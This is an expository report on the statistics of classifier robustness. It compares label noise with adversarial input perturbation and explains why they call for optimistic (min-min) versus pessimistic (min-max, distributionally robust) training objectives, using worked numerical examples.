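# Label noise and adversarial input perturbation: why they call for different robust objectives

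## What are label noise and adversarial input perturbation?

Label noise and adversarial input perturbation can both cause a classifier to give wrong answers. A classifier is a program that learns to sort things into categories from labeled examples, such as scans marked healthy or diseased. Label noise means that some of those labels are wrong. Adversarial input perturbation happens later, when the classifier is in use and somebody makes a small change to its input, perhaps to a few pixels, to cause a wrong answer. Engineers and statisticians use "robustness" for resistance to either problem, although researchers have traditionally studied the two separately, as Jana and Ghosh note in *rSDNet* (2026).

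### Learning from examples

The input x is the data a classifier predicts from, which statisticians call the covariate. For a scan, x is the list of pixel values. The label y is the category, written as +1 or −1 when there are two categories. A predictor f maps x to a score, whose sign is the predicted label. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad one prediction is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Neural networks usually train on cross-entropy instead, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

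What matters in the end is the expected loss on future cases, with unaltered inputs and true labels. This is the clean risk:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here E stands for the average over the process that generates pairs (x, y). Nobody knows that process exactly, so training replaces the expectation with an average over n collected examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and picks, from some family of predictors, the one with the smallest average. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. The substitution is reasonable because averages of many independent terms settle down. For one predictor fixed in advance and 10,000 independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation) puts the chance that the average 0–1 loss is off by 0.02 or more below one in a thousand. The predictor that training picks needs a stronger argument, since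 the search favours predictors that this particular sample happens to flatter, but if the family is not too rich a larger sample takes care of that as well.

A larger sample does not correct a mismatch between the training examples and future cases. The argument depends on the assumptions that each yᵢ is the true label of xᵢ and that inputs in use come from the same process as inputs in training. Label noise violates the first assumption, and adversarial perturbation violates the second.

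### Wrong labels

Label noise is any process that makes the recorded label ỹ differ from the true label y on some training examples, and the noise rate η is the probability that they differ. Training then minimises the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ), which is a different quantity from the one above. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses "risk" only for true labels and calls the version with recorded labels a disagreement rate. The distinction is useful because a predictor that is always right still disagrees with every wrong label.

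Label noise is an ordinary problem in cancer imaging. Two specialists may read the same image differently because their training or diagnostic thresholds differ, and, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, the same specialist can also be inconsistent over time, often because of fatigue or cognitive bias. Large chest X-ray datasets such as ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images) and MIMIC-CXR (371,920) have another source of error, because their labels come mainly from software that extracts findings from radiologists' free-text reports. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* traces wrong labels to ambiguous terms, grammatical mistakes made in haste and the many ways doctors express doubt.

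The difficulty of handling label errors depends largely on what affects the chance of an error, and theorists have a standard series of models that differ in this respect. The mildest is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988. Every label flips independently with the same probability η, regardless of the input or the true label. The rate must be below one half, because at one half the observed labels carry no information about the true ones.

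In class-conditional noise, η₊ is the probability that a true +1 is recorded as −1, and η₋ is the probability that a true −1 is recorded as +1. Suppose a clinic records 60 of every 100 true positives as negative, and 10 of every 100 true negatives as positive. Although most true positives are mislabeled, a recorded positive is still evidence of a true positive, because 40 of every 100 true positives receive that label, compared with 10 of every 100 true negatives. The usual condition, η₊ + η₋ < 1, guarantees this because it is equivalent to 1 − η₊ > η₋. With more than two categories, the rates form a noise transition matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a true i is recorded as j. In cancer data this matrix is usually asymmetric, and the cancer-imaging review gives high-grade dysplasia and invasive malignancy as examples of the categories involved.

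In instance-dependent noise, the rate of label errors varies with the input, so a blurred scan is mislabelled more often than a sharp one. The rate may also vary with the true label, and *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) argues that real errors should depend on both. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labelling as the typical example of class-dependent noise and medical image diagnosis as the canonical example of instance-dependent noise. Medical diagnosis can involve both kinds, because two diseases can be easy to confuse and some images of them are harder to label than others.

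This dependence makes learning harder because the errors can cluster. With one constant rate, wrong labels lie scattered among right ones in every neighbourhood of inputs. If the same sort of scan draws the same mistake most of the time, the mistake looks just like a real feature of the data. Theorists therefore restrict how bad things may get at any input. Massart noise requires η(x) ≤ η_b < 1/2 for some fixed bound η_b, so the true label keeps a majority at every x. Tsybakov noise lets the rate approach one half, typically near the boundary between the classes, but limits how many inputs are that bad:

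P( η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t ) ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2,

with constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1. At α = 1/2 the exponent is 1, and at most a share A·t of the inputs can have a rate within t of one half.

In the last model, malicious classification noise, an adversary gets a chance to interfere with each example independently with probability η. When it does, it may record either label, and it can base that choice on everything that has happened so far. For a learner that minimises average error, this need not be much worse than random flipping. Diochnos shows that malicious noise is statistically no harder to learn from than random noise when some predictor in the family is perfect on clean data and the learner knows an upper bound on η that is below one half. An informal reason is that the adversary's chances come at random, so it cannot expect to spoil more than a share η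 of the labels in any region, and flipping at every chance reproduces random noise.

The adversary becomes dangerous when it can choose which examples to corrupt. Diochnos classes this as a poisoning attack and gives an example in which flipping a fairly modest number of labels leads the learner to a catastrophically bad predictor. An adversary that can rewrite training inputs as well as labels severely limits learning even when the examples it can corrupt are selected at random. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no learner can then guarantee an error below τ once the corruption rate reaches τ/(1+τ), which is about 9% for a target error of 10%.

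Labels can also be quantities, such as a blood measurement, in which case errors vary in size. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) studied such errors in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, using a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy where the treated group had haemoglobin levels 6.9 g/L higher. They simulated 50,000 smaller trials with different measurement errors. Classical error adds a random amount with mean zero, unrelated to anything else. When they used it to raise the spread of the readings by 75%, the average estimate stayed at the true value, but the chance of missing the effect rose from about 20% to 38%. Systematic error depends on the true value. Readings 5% too high in both groups moved the estimate to 7.2 g/L. Differential error depends on the group, which corresponds to the input here. When only the treated group's readings were 5% too high,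 the estimate was 13.3 g/L, because 5% of a baseline near 120 g/L adds about 6 g/L unrelated to iron.

Differential error is the continuous counterpart of instance-dependent label noise. Random flipping does not correspond to classical error in the same way, because a flip can only lower a +1 or raise a −1. If labels flip with probability η, the average recorded label is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η for a true +1 and −(1 − 2η) for a true −1. Random flipping therefore shrinks the average label toward zero, as a systematic error would, but keeps its sign as long as η is below one half.

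### Altered inputs

In adversarial input perturbation, the training data may be perfect. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites well-known cases in which a vision system misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs and altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. NIST calls this an evasion attack. The attacker replaces an input x to the trained model with x′, chosen to make the model err, subject to the distance limit ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

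Limiting the size of a perturbation requires a way to measure distance. The maximum norm lets every pixel change by up to ε, while the Euclidean norm limits the combined size of all the changes, so the same ε can describe different attackers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the resulting ball around x as an explicit and reproducible statement of the attacker's power; it is not a theory of what people perceive as similar.

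The adversarial risk is the expected loss when the attacker always finds the worst permitted input:

R_adv(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

An ordinary case (x, y) arrives first, and then the attacker, who can see x and f, picks x′. The label y stays that of the original input, although *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) also describes definitions that compare the prediction with the model's own answer on x or with the true label of x′. Under the 0–1 loss, the inner maximum equals 1 if f gives the wrong answer at any point in the ball, so the adversarial risk is the share of cases in which some permitted change produces a mistake. Leaving x unchanged is also permitted, so the adversarial risk is never below the clean risk, and the two are equal at ε = 0.

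Random error in the inputs is milder than adversarial perturbation. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, list it as attribute noise, in which features are randomly altered or missing while labels stay the same. Suppose the model errs on one thousandth of the ball around some x. Noise spread evenly over the ball lands in that region one time in a thousand, whereas an attacker picks a point there every time.

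### A running example

A problem with one number as input is enough to compare the two. Let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and let the true label be the sign of x. The noise rate is η = 0.2 and the attacker's limit is ε = 0.1.

The learner sees pairs (x, ỹ). Each x is exact, and each label ỹ is the sign of x with probability 0.8 and the opposite sign with probability 0.2, independently of everything else. For example, the pair (0.37, −1) has a flipped label, but the learner can't tell this from the pair alone.

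The attacker acts after training and cannot change the training pairs. It knows f and may replace any x with any x′ such that |x′ − x| ≤ 0.1. For example, it can move x = 0.37 anywhere from 0.27 to 0.47, and the correct answer is still +1.

Flipped labels and shifted inputs can both loosely be called noise, and a cautious designer might want protection against the worst case of each. But the usual remedies treat high-loss training examples in opposite ways. When labels may be wrong, a very high loss suggests that the example is mislabelled. Cross-entropy penalises confident disagreement with the label so heavily that networks tend to memorise mislabelled examples and, as Jana and Ghosh describe, then generalise poorly. Many remedies therefore reduce the influence of high-loss examples or drop them. Adversarial training, which Jana and Ghosh call the dominant defence against input attacks,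 instead searches the neighbourhood of every training input for the point where the loss is highest, and fits the model to that point.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the contrast as optimism versus pessimism. A min-min objective chooses the model together with the most favourable plausible version of the data, while a min-max objective chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible version. A designer who has mislabelled training data and may also face an attacker seems to need both, but the min-min objective gives less weight to the same points that the min-max objective gives more weight to.

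## Why does it matter whether the error happens before or after training?

Blanchet and colleagues base the choice between a min-min and a min-max objective on whether the error happens before or after training. They distinguish three distributions that the usual account of learning treats as one: the true distribution D of inputs and labels, the distribution D_train that produced the training data, and the distribution D_use of the data the model is used on.

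If D, D_train and D_use are the same, sampling error is the only concern. Blanchet and colleagues call it contamination when only D_train differs from D, as with label noise, and distributional shift when only D_use differs from D, as with adversarial perturbation.

When an attacker perturbs inputs, D_use also depends on the model. In the running example, if the classifier switches from −1 to +1 at x = 0, the attacker moves every input between 0 and 0.1 to just below zero, so D_use contains slightly negative inputs whose correct label is +1. A classifier that switched at 0.05 would result in a different D_use.

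### The order of play

Blanchet and colleagues describe each situation as a game between a statistician, who wants a small loss, and an adversary, who wants a large one. The adversary may be a real attacker or may only represent bad luck.

Under contamination, the adversary moves first by picking D_train from some set of corrupted versions of D, and the statistician chooses an estimator after seeing a sample from D_train. Under shift, the statistician commits to a model first, and the adversary then picks D_use. Moving second is an advantage because the second player can respond to the first player's move. The adversary's information also differs. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever corrupts training data, unlike an attacker at deployment, does not have the model the learner will later select.

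A statistician who moves second can look for traces of what the adversary did. Blanchet and colleagues therefore define a rectification set, R, which contains the distributions that the data might have had before contamination, and propose the objective

min over θ, min over Q in R, of E_Q[ ℓ(θ, z) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, z for one example (a pair of input and label in classification) and E_Q for the average when examples come from Q. A statistician who moves first has no traces to look for, since nothing has happened yet. The corresponding objective is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO),

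min over θ, max over Q in B, of E_Q[ ℓ(θ, z) ],

where B is the ambiguity set, usually all distributions within some radius ρ of the observed data. R is often a ball around the observed data as well. The difference lies in the interpretation, because R holds possible pasts and B holds possible futures.

The contamination game is max-min, but its objective is min-min. The game's max represents the adversary's contamination of the data, and the objective's inner min represents the statistician's attempt to undo it. Blanchet and colleagues claim only that the game motivates the objective, not that it implies it, and critics have objected to this gap.

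The term "distributional robustness" makes it easy to confuse errors before training with errors after it, because its meaning has changed. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) recounts that Huber coined the term in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers. It now mostly refers to protection against the worst case.

### Five observations

Suppose we estimate one number θ from the observations 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 under squared loss, (θ − z)². Ordinary averaging gives 2. Now suppose one observation can be deleted.

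Under min-min the statistician chooses the deletion. Dropping the 10 leaves four zeros, θ = 0 fits them perfectly, and the loss is 0.

Under min-max the adversary chooses the deletion after seeing θ. For any θ below 5 the most harmful choice is to drop a zero, which makes the average loss

[3θ² + (10 − θ)²] / 4.

This is smallest at θ = 2.5, where it equals 18.75. For θ above 5, the adversary would drop the 10 instead and the loss θ² would exceed 25, so the min-max answer is 2.5.

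Both answers come from the same set of weights. Jiang and Xie, in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, give each of N observations a weight of at most 1/k and require the weights to sum to one. Here N = 5 and k = 4. The smallest weighted loss is then the average of the four smallest losses, and minimising it over the model is least trimmed squares, a standard outlier-resistant form of regression. The largest weighted loss is the average of the four largest losses, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. Jiang and Xie call the min-min version, which minimises over both the weights and the model, distributionally favourable optimisation.

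Which answer is right depends on where the 10 came from. The table gives the expected loss of each answer on future cases.

| What the 10 is | Loss at 0 (min-min) | Loss at 2 (averaging) | Loss at 2.5 (min-max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recording error; the true values are all 0 | **0** | 4 | 6.25 |
| A real case that stays at one in five | 20 | **16** | 16.25 |
| A real case that rises to one in four | 25 | 19 | **18.75** |

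If the 10 is a recording error, 0 is right, and min-max does worse than doing nothing. If it is a real case that will become more common, 2.5 is right, and deleting it is the worst choice of the three. The five numbers are identical in every row, so the analyst needs another source, such as a repeat measurement or the person who typed the value, to learn which row applies.

Misplaced pessimism does little harm in this table only because the bad entry, 10, is fairly close to 0. If the bad entry is 1,000, averaging gives 200 and min-max gives 250, while min-min still gives 0. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the average, that share is one observation in n, and min-max gives that observation more weight. Min-min with one deletion can handle one bad entry but not two. If the entries are 0,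 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, it returns 250.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, also found this problem on large real tasks with subpopulation shift, where the test cases come from only part of the training population. DRO performed relatively poorly and was severely unstable, and they identified its sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause. A modified risk that kept DRO from overfitting potential outliers improved both performance and stability.

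Optimistic objectives are harder to minimize because the smallest of several convex (bowl-shaped) functions usually isn't convex, while the largest always is. *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2024) studies this difficulty. For example, with the numbers 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 and two deletions, the best answer is 0, but there is a second low point at θ ≈ 6.67, where the statistician has deleted two zeros. A search that starts at 8 and only moves downhill stops there.

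### Why not clean the data first?

Deleting suspicious values and then training as usual, instead of using a min-min objective, can miss values that are harmful but don't look unusual. Jiang and Xie give an example in which a planner chooses x ≥ 1 now and must later find some y between 0 and 10 with |ξ|·y ≥ x, where ξ is a standard normal random number. When |ξ| is below 0.1, no such y exists, and the loss is infinite. This happens in about 8% of cases, and they lie in the centre of the bell curve, so a rule that deletes extreme values would miss them. Mislabelled examples are similar. In the pair (0.37, −1) from the running example, the input and the label are both ordinary, and the pair stands out only when compared with the predictions of a model that has roughly learned the labelling rule.

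*Automatic Outlier Rectification* combines cleaning and fitting, and moves suspicious points instead of deleting them. Its rectification set contains every distribution that the statistician can reach by moving the data at limited total cost. The cost of moving a point must grow more slowly than the distance, for instance as its square root. For the observations 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, moving the 10 to 0 then costs √10 ≈ 3.2, while moving all five points to their average of 2 costs √8 + 4√2 ≈ 8.5. With squared distance the order reverses, because the first option costs 100 and the second costs 80. The lowest-cost correction then moves the good points towards the bad one, so the error still affects the estimate.

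### Huber contamination

The cap of 1/4 in the example may look arbitrary, but it follows from the oldest formal model of bad data. In Huber's contamination model of 1964,

D_train = (1 − ε)·D + ε·H,

where ε is the share of bad data and H is any distribution at all. Since ε·H can't be negative, (1 − ε)·D never exceeds D_train, and therefore

D ≤ D_train / (1 − ε).

With five equally weighted observations and ε = 0.2, no observation can have a true weight above (1/5)/0.8 = 1/4. Ignoring sampling error, the set in the example contains exactly the true distributions possible under Huber's model.

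Random classification noise fits Huber's model with ε = η and H equal to the true distribution with every label reversed. If the noise rate varies with the class or the input, ε has to be as large as the highest rate, because Huber's adversary can add bad data but can't remove good data. Blanchet and colleagues list a looser model that allows both. It requires only that D_train and D be within ε in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For label noise, ε then needs to be no larger than the average noise rate. In a still harsher model, the adversary inspects the finished sample and replaces up to a fraction ε of it with anything it likes, much as in a poisoning attack.

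### Timing and location are separate questions

Label errors usually happen before training and changes to inputs after it, as in this report so far, but each can happen at either time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Label** | Software misreads a radiologist's report and records pneumonia for a healthy chest. | A hospital lowers its threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure, so the same reading now has a different correct label. |
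| **Input** | A faulty cuff adds 5 units to some of the blood pressures in the training data. | An attacker alters the image of a stop sign so that a car's vision system misreads it. |

The lower row is the more instructive, because the same mathematical object, an error in the inputs, calls for opposite treatment in its two cells. Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder (2017), in *The Trimmed Lasso*, set two forms of linear regression side by side. Total least squares looks for the most favourable correction Δ to the inputs, and robust regression guards against the least favourable one. With a single feature the effect is easy to derive. Let x be the list of recorded inputs, y the list of outcomes and β the slope, and let the error Δ have length at most ρ. The residuals are y − β(x + Δ), and by the triangle inequality their length is

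at most ‖y − βx‖ + ρ|β|, and at least ‖y − βx‖ − ρ|β| (or zero, if that is negative).

Min-max minimises the upper expression, which penalises steep slopes. Min-min minimises the lower one, which rewards them.

The right correction depends on when the error occurs. Random errors in the training inputs flatten a fitted line, so a correction should steepen it. If someone will alter inputs after training, a flatter line limits how far the prediction can move. With several features and a separate error bound μ for each, the min-max penalty becomes μ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the Lasso penalty. The Lasso is a very common method for keeping regression models simple, so many analysts who use it are guarding against shifted inputs without intending to.

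In every case, the effect of the error depends on whether the data differ between training and use. If the clinic keeps the faulty cuff and its error follows the same pattern, future readings will resemble the training readings, so an analyst who wants to predict from the future readings should leave the training inputs unchanged.

An application can also fall into several cells at once. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) addresses DRO when the training data contain outliers. Jiang and Xie propose nesting a favourable objective inside a worst-case one.

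### Is an optimistic objective robust at all?

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that optimism is the opposite of robustness. The five observations help show why. If one record in five may be bad, the true distribution could be any that respects the cap of 1/4, with a mean anywhere from 0 to 2.5. Min-min gives 0 because the distribution with that mean is the easiest to fit, but it isn't necessarily the most likely. The min-min loss of 0 is a lower limit on the loss the analyst will face, and the min-max loss of 18.75 is an upper limit on the loss from using the min-max answer. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to use the upper limit, even though the contamination happened before training.

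Chan and colleagues start instead from a confidence set, the smallest set of distributions that contains the true one with a chosen probability when some of the data are corrupt. Total variation distance accounts for the corruption. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising a sample would be under a candidate distribution, accounts for sampling error. Roughly, a candidate is in the set if changing a small share of it gives a distribution under which the observed sample would not be too surprising. The analyst then minimises the worst loss over the set, which is a min-max approach to contamination.

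Without further assumptions, the result can be very cautious. If we ignore sampling error in the same five observations, and assume that all values lie between 0 and 10 and that corruption may have altered a fifth of the data, then one of the zeros may really have been a 10. The true data could therefore contain 40% tens, and the min-max estimate is 4. That seems perverse if the 10 is a typing error. Chan and colleagues attribute such caution to the lack of assumptions about the truth. If the analyst knows that true values follow a bell curve with a spread of about 1, the centre must be near 0, because no curve centred at 4 would produce four zeros. They prove that under assumptions of this kind their set is never larger than the confidence set built on Huber's own optimal estimator. On this view, an analyst can reject outliers only after assuming some structure for the clean data.

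Defenders of min-min can reply with the estimators it reproduces, many of which are the classical tools of robust statistics. Besides least trimmed squares, Jiang and Xie recover Winsorised regression, which replaces the largest squared errors with a cutoff value taken from the data, and the Huber-skip estimator, which caps every squared error at a fixed number. They also recover the median, and the derivation is short. Give observation zᵢ a positive weight wᵢ, require the sum of 1/wᵢ to equal n², and choose the weights that make Σ wᵢ(θ − zᵢ)² smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

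Σ wᵢ(θ − zᵢ)² · Σ 1/wᵢ ≥ ( Σ |θ − zᵢ| )²,

and suitable weights achieve equality. The best-case loss is therefore the square of the average absolute error, and the median minimises that. The weights need not sum to one, though, so this set is looser than a set of probability distributions.

The reply shows that min-min belongs to the robust tradition, but some of that tradition's own methods fail its classical test. The test requires a bounded influence curve, which measures how far an estimate moves, per unit of contamination, when a tiny share of bad data is added. Jiang and Xie give an example with 100 values, ten each of the numbers 1 to 10. The 90th percentile is 9, but adding any share of 11s, however small, raises it to 10, so the movement per unit is infinite. They say trimming fails too, but in this example it fails only if the trimmed average keeps or drops tied values as a block.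 With capped weights, adding a share δ of 11s moves the average of the lowest 90% from 5 to 5 + 5δ, and adding the same share of millions moves it no further. Jiang and Xie consider the classical test too strict and replace it with a condition that, in essence, some distribution in the set keeps the expected loss finite. That condition rules out disastrous estimates but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

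A theorem that Blanchet and colleagues draw from work by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt does address accuracy. Suppose the true distribution has tails no heavier than a bell curve of scale σ, and D_train lies within ε of it in total variation. The statistician estimates the mean of d numbers from n examples, using min-min over those distributions near the data that are "resilient", meaning that deleting a small share of one barely moves its mean. With high probability the error is then at most a constant times

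σ·( ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n) ),

and no method can improve on how this depends on ε, d and n. More data shrink the d/n term but leave the ε term as it is. The guarantee needs resilience just as Chan and colleagues need their bell curve, so both sides have to assume something about what clean data look like. They still disagree about what to do with the candidates that remain.

Label noise often gives the analyst much more structure to work with. In the running example, the error rate is the same everywhere, so four in five of the labels recorded near any x away from zero are correct. The analyst can therefore recover the true rule without choosing between optimism and pessimism.

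## Why can label noise be absorbed into the loss when input error cannot?

In the running example, one label in five is wrong, yet the classifier that agrees best with the recorded labels is also the best one for the true labels. With random errors in the inputs, this is not guaranteed. Iacovissi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing training on corrupted data with training on clean data under an altered objective. They work out how the objective must change for both to have the same best achievable risk, which is the lowest expected loss of any model in the chosen family. If the corruption affects only the labels, changing the loss is enough. If it affects the inputs, the family of models changes along with the loss, and in general the two changes cannot be separated.

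### Corruption as a table of probabilities

The tool for this comparison is the Markov kernel. When there are finitely many possibilities, a Markov kernel is a table of probabilities with one row for each true value and one column for each recorded value, so every row adds up to one. The noise transition matrix is an example. For random flips at η = 0.2 it is

| True label | Recorded +1 | Recorded −1 |
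|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, write the same table on its side, with columns that add up to one, and restrict themselves to finite sets because they care mostly about labels. For a continuous input the table has infinitely many rows, and each row is a distribution over recorded values.

Label noise rates may depend on more than the true label. Iacovissi and colleagues adapt an example from criminal justice, where a model should predict reoffending but the data record only rearrests. They suppose that the police never rearrest anyone who has not reoffended, and that they miss 10% of Black reoffenders and 20% of white ones. If half of each group reoffends, the recorded rate is 45% for Black people and 40% for white people.

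This suggests a way to classify corruptions, by what they change and by what the chance of each change depends on.

| Corruption | What changes | What the chance of a change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Label | Nothing |
| Class-conditional noise | Label | True label |
| Instance-dependent noise | Label | Input |
| Instance- and label-dependent noise | Label | Input and true label |
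| Attribute noise | Input | Input |
| Style transfer (redrawing an image in another style) | Input | Label |
| Adversarial noise | Input | Input and label |

One kernel for the inputs and one for the labels can also act together, and Iacovissi and colleagues count seven feasible pairings. Adding the kernels that don't split into an input part and a label part makes the list exhaustive, because for any clean distribution and any corrupted one, some kernel maps the first to the second. But one kernel that always works ignores the clean example and draws a fresh one from the corrupted distribution, so we can't learn how the errors arose from the fact that a kernel exists. For example, if a hospital keeps only the records of severe cases, a kernel can't describe how the other records were dropped, because its probabilities for each clean record must add up to one. Some kernel produces the same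 final distribution, but it doesn't describe the selection.

### Flipped labels

Take one true case (x, y) and a model f. Under random flips at rate η, the expected loss on this case is

ℓ′(f(x), y) = (1 − η)·ℓ(f(x), y) + η·ℓ(f(x), −y).

Averaging over all cases gives

E[ ℓ(f(x), ỹ) ] = E[ ℓ′(f(x), y) ],

with noisy labels and the old loss on the left, and true labels and the new loss on the right. The equation holds for every f, so the lowest value over any family of models is also the same on both sides. Iacovissi and colleagues assume a bounded loss so that they can swap the order of the two averages, but the swap is valid for any loss that is never negative, including cross-entropy and squared error.

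The new loss ℓ′ needs only the score f(x) and the label y, as every ordinary loss does. Under the 0–1 loss it is especially simple, since ℓ(f(x), −y) is then 1 − ℓ(f(x), y) and

ℓ′ = η + (1 − 2η)·ℓ.

At a label noise rate of η = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 for a correct prediction and 0.8 for a wrong one. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26% of the recorded labels, and a perfect one disagrees with 20%. Classifiers therefore rank in the same order as they would on clean labels.

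With other losses, the noise can change which model is best. Suppose a model gives probability p to +1 on a case whose true label is +1. Cross-entropy on the true label is smallest at p = 1, but the altered loss, −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p), is smallest at p = 0.8. The predicted label is unchanged, but the best model for the noisy data is less confident than it should be.

Unequal flip rates can do more damage. For the clinic that mislabels 60% of true positives and 10% of true negatives, the altered 0–1 loss on a true positive is 0.6 for a correct prediction and 0.4 for a mistake. On a true negative, it is 0.1 for a correct prediction and 0.9 for a mistake. The classifier that minimizes this loss therefore predicts "negative" for everyone, even though a recorded positive is good evidence of a true one. All of this damage is in the loss, and an analyst who knows the two rates can invert the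 altered loss to recover the clean risk.

### Noisy inputs

Now leave the labels alone and record x + u instead of x, where u is a random error independent of x and y. The same steps give the expected loss on one true case as

the average over u of ℓ(f(x + u), y).

This depends on the predictions of f at every point that the error can reach, and f(x) alone doesn't determine those.

In the running example, let u be uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and compare a classifier that switches from −1 to +1 at 0 with one that switches at 0.04. Both correctly predict +1 at x = 0.05. The error moves this input below 0 in 25% of cases and below 0.04 in 45%, so the expected losses are 0.25 and 0.45. A loss that depended only on the prediction at x and the label would be the same for both classifiers.

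Such differences do not cancel in the overall average either. If the classifier switches at some t between 0 and 0.1, its expected 0–1 loss on the noisy inputs is 0.025 + 2.5t². On clean inputs, the expected value of any ordinary loss is linear in t, because moving the switch point only changes a share t/2 of the cases from correct to wrong. No ordinary loss on clean inputs can therefore equal 0.025 + 2.5t² across this range.

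Iacovissi and colleagues express this through the set of functions that training searches, one function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for each model f. Label noise replaces ℓ and keeps the models. Input noise blurs the whole composite function, and the result generally doesn't factor into some new loss applied to some family of models. Squared loss is a convenient case for seeing what the blurring does. The average of (f(x + u) − y)² over u equals

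(f̄(x) − y)² + V(x),

where f̄(x) is the average of f(x + u) and V(x) is its variance. The first term contains a smoothed model in place of f. For a step from −1 to +1 at zero, f̄ is a ramp that climbs from −1 at x = −0.1 to +1 at x = 0.1, and no family of step functions contains a ramp. The second term penalises models that change quickly near x.

Input noise can move the best decision boundary even when the noise is symmetric. Suppose the true label switches from −1 to +1 at 0, inputs just below 0 are three times as common as inputs just above it, and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. An input recorded as 0.04 can then have any true value between −0.06 and 0.14. The negative part of that range has weight 3 × 0.06 = 0.18 and the positive part has weight 0.14, so most inputs recorded as 0.04 have the label −1. The best classifier for the noisy data therefore switches at 0.05, where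 the two weights are equal, instead of at 0. Random label flips with probability below one half can't move the boundary, because the true label keeps its majority at every x.

Correcting for input noise also requires a loss that depends on the whole model f. Iacovissi and colleagues define the corrected loss for a recorded case by averaging the original loss over the true cases that could have produced it. They use a small neural network with two hidden units to show why this loss needs f. In one region of the input space both units are inactive, so the network predicts fifty-fifty for every input there. A loss that depends only on the prediction must treat all those inputs alike, but their true values may lie outside the region and get quite different predictions.

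The averaging also requires knowing the clean distribution. Suppose the running example contains a recorded input of 0.05 with the label +1, and the error is at most 0.1. The true input was then between −0.05 and 0.15. Since the true label is the sign of x, the label +1 rules out the negative values, but an analyst can use that fact only if they already know the rule that training was supposed to find. Iacovissi and colleagues present their formulas as evidence that correction is far more complicated for inputs than for labels, even under optimistic assumptions. They don't offer the formulas as a practical tool.

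### The regression counterpart

Statisticians have long known that straight-line fitting has the same asymmetry. Let the outcome be y = β₀x plus some scatter, with x and y both centred at zero, and suppose we fit a slope β by least squares.

First add an independent error e, with mean zero and variance σₑ², to the outcome. The average of (y + e − βx)² over e is

(y − βx)² + σₑ².

The extra term doesn't contain β, so the best slope is still β₀. The error only makes the estimate less precise, as in the simulated iron trials. If the error variance equals the variance of the original scatter, the analyst needs twice as many observations to estimate the slope equally precisely.

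Next add an independent error u, with mean zero and variance σᵤ², to the input instead. The average of (y − β(x + u))² over u is

(y − βx)² + β²σᵤ².

This extra term does contain β, and it penalises steep slopes. Averaging over x and y as well, and dropping what doesn't depend on β, leaves β²σₓ² − 2ββ₀σₓ² + β²σᵤ², which is smallest at

β = β₀ · σₓ² / (σₓ² + σᵤ²).

If the true input has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, the fitted slope converges to 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the true slope, and collecting more data does not correct the 20% shortfall. Epidemiologists call this ratio the attenuation factor. For logistic regression, the standard linear method for classification, the factor is only an approximation. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the approximation works when the effect is small to moderate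 or the error is small.

The fit needs no correction if future inputs carry the same error. If only the training inputs carry it, the analyst should divide the fitted slope by 0.8. This correction requires knowing the error variance, and it multiplies the standard error by 1.25. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains more generally that suitable methods can undo the bias when the error distribution is known, but the estimate becomes more variable.

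With several inputs, measurement error in one can bias the coefficients of the others as well as shrink its own. Suppose an outcome rises by 1 for each unit of salt intake and doesn't depend on age. Let salt and age each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the salt measurement have an error variance of 0.25. Regressing the outcome on measured salt and age gives a coefficient of 0.75 for salt and 0.125 for age. Age has a nonzero coefficient because it helps predict the part of true salt intake that the measurement misses. The same amount of error in the outcome would have left the coefficients at 1 and 0 on average.

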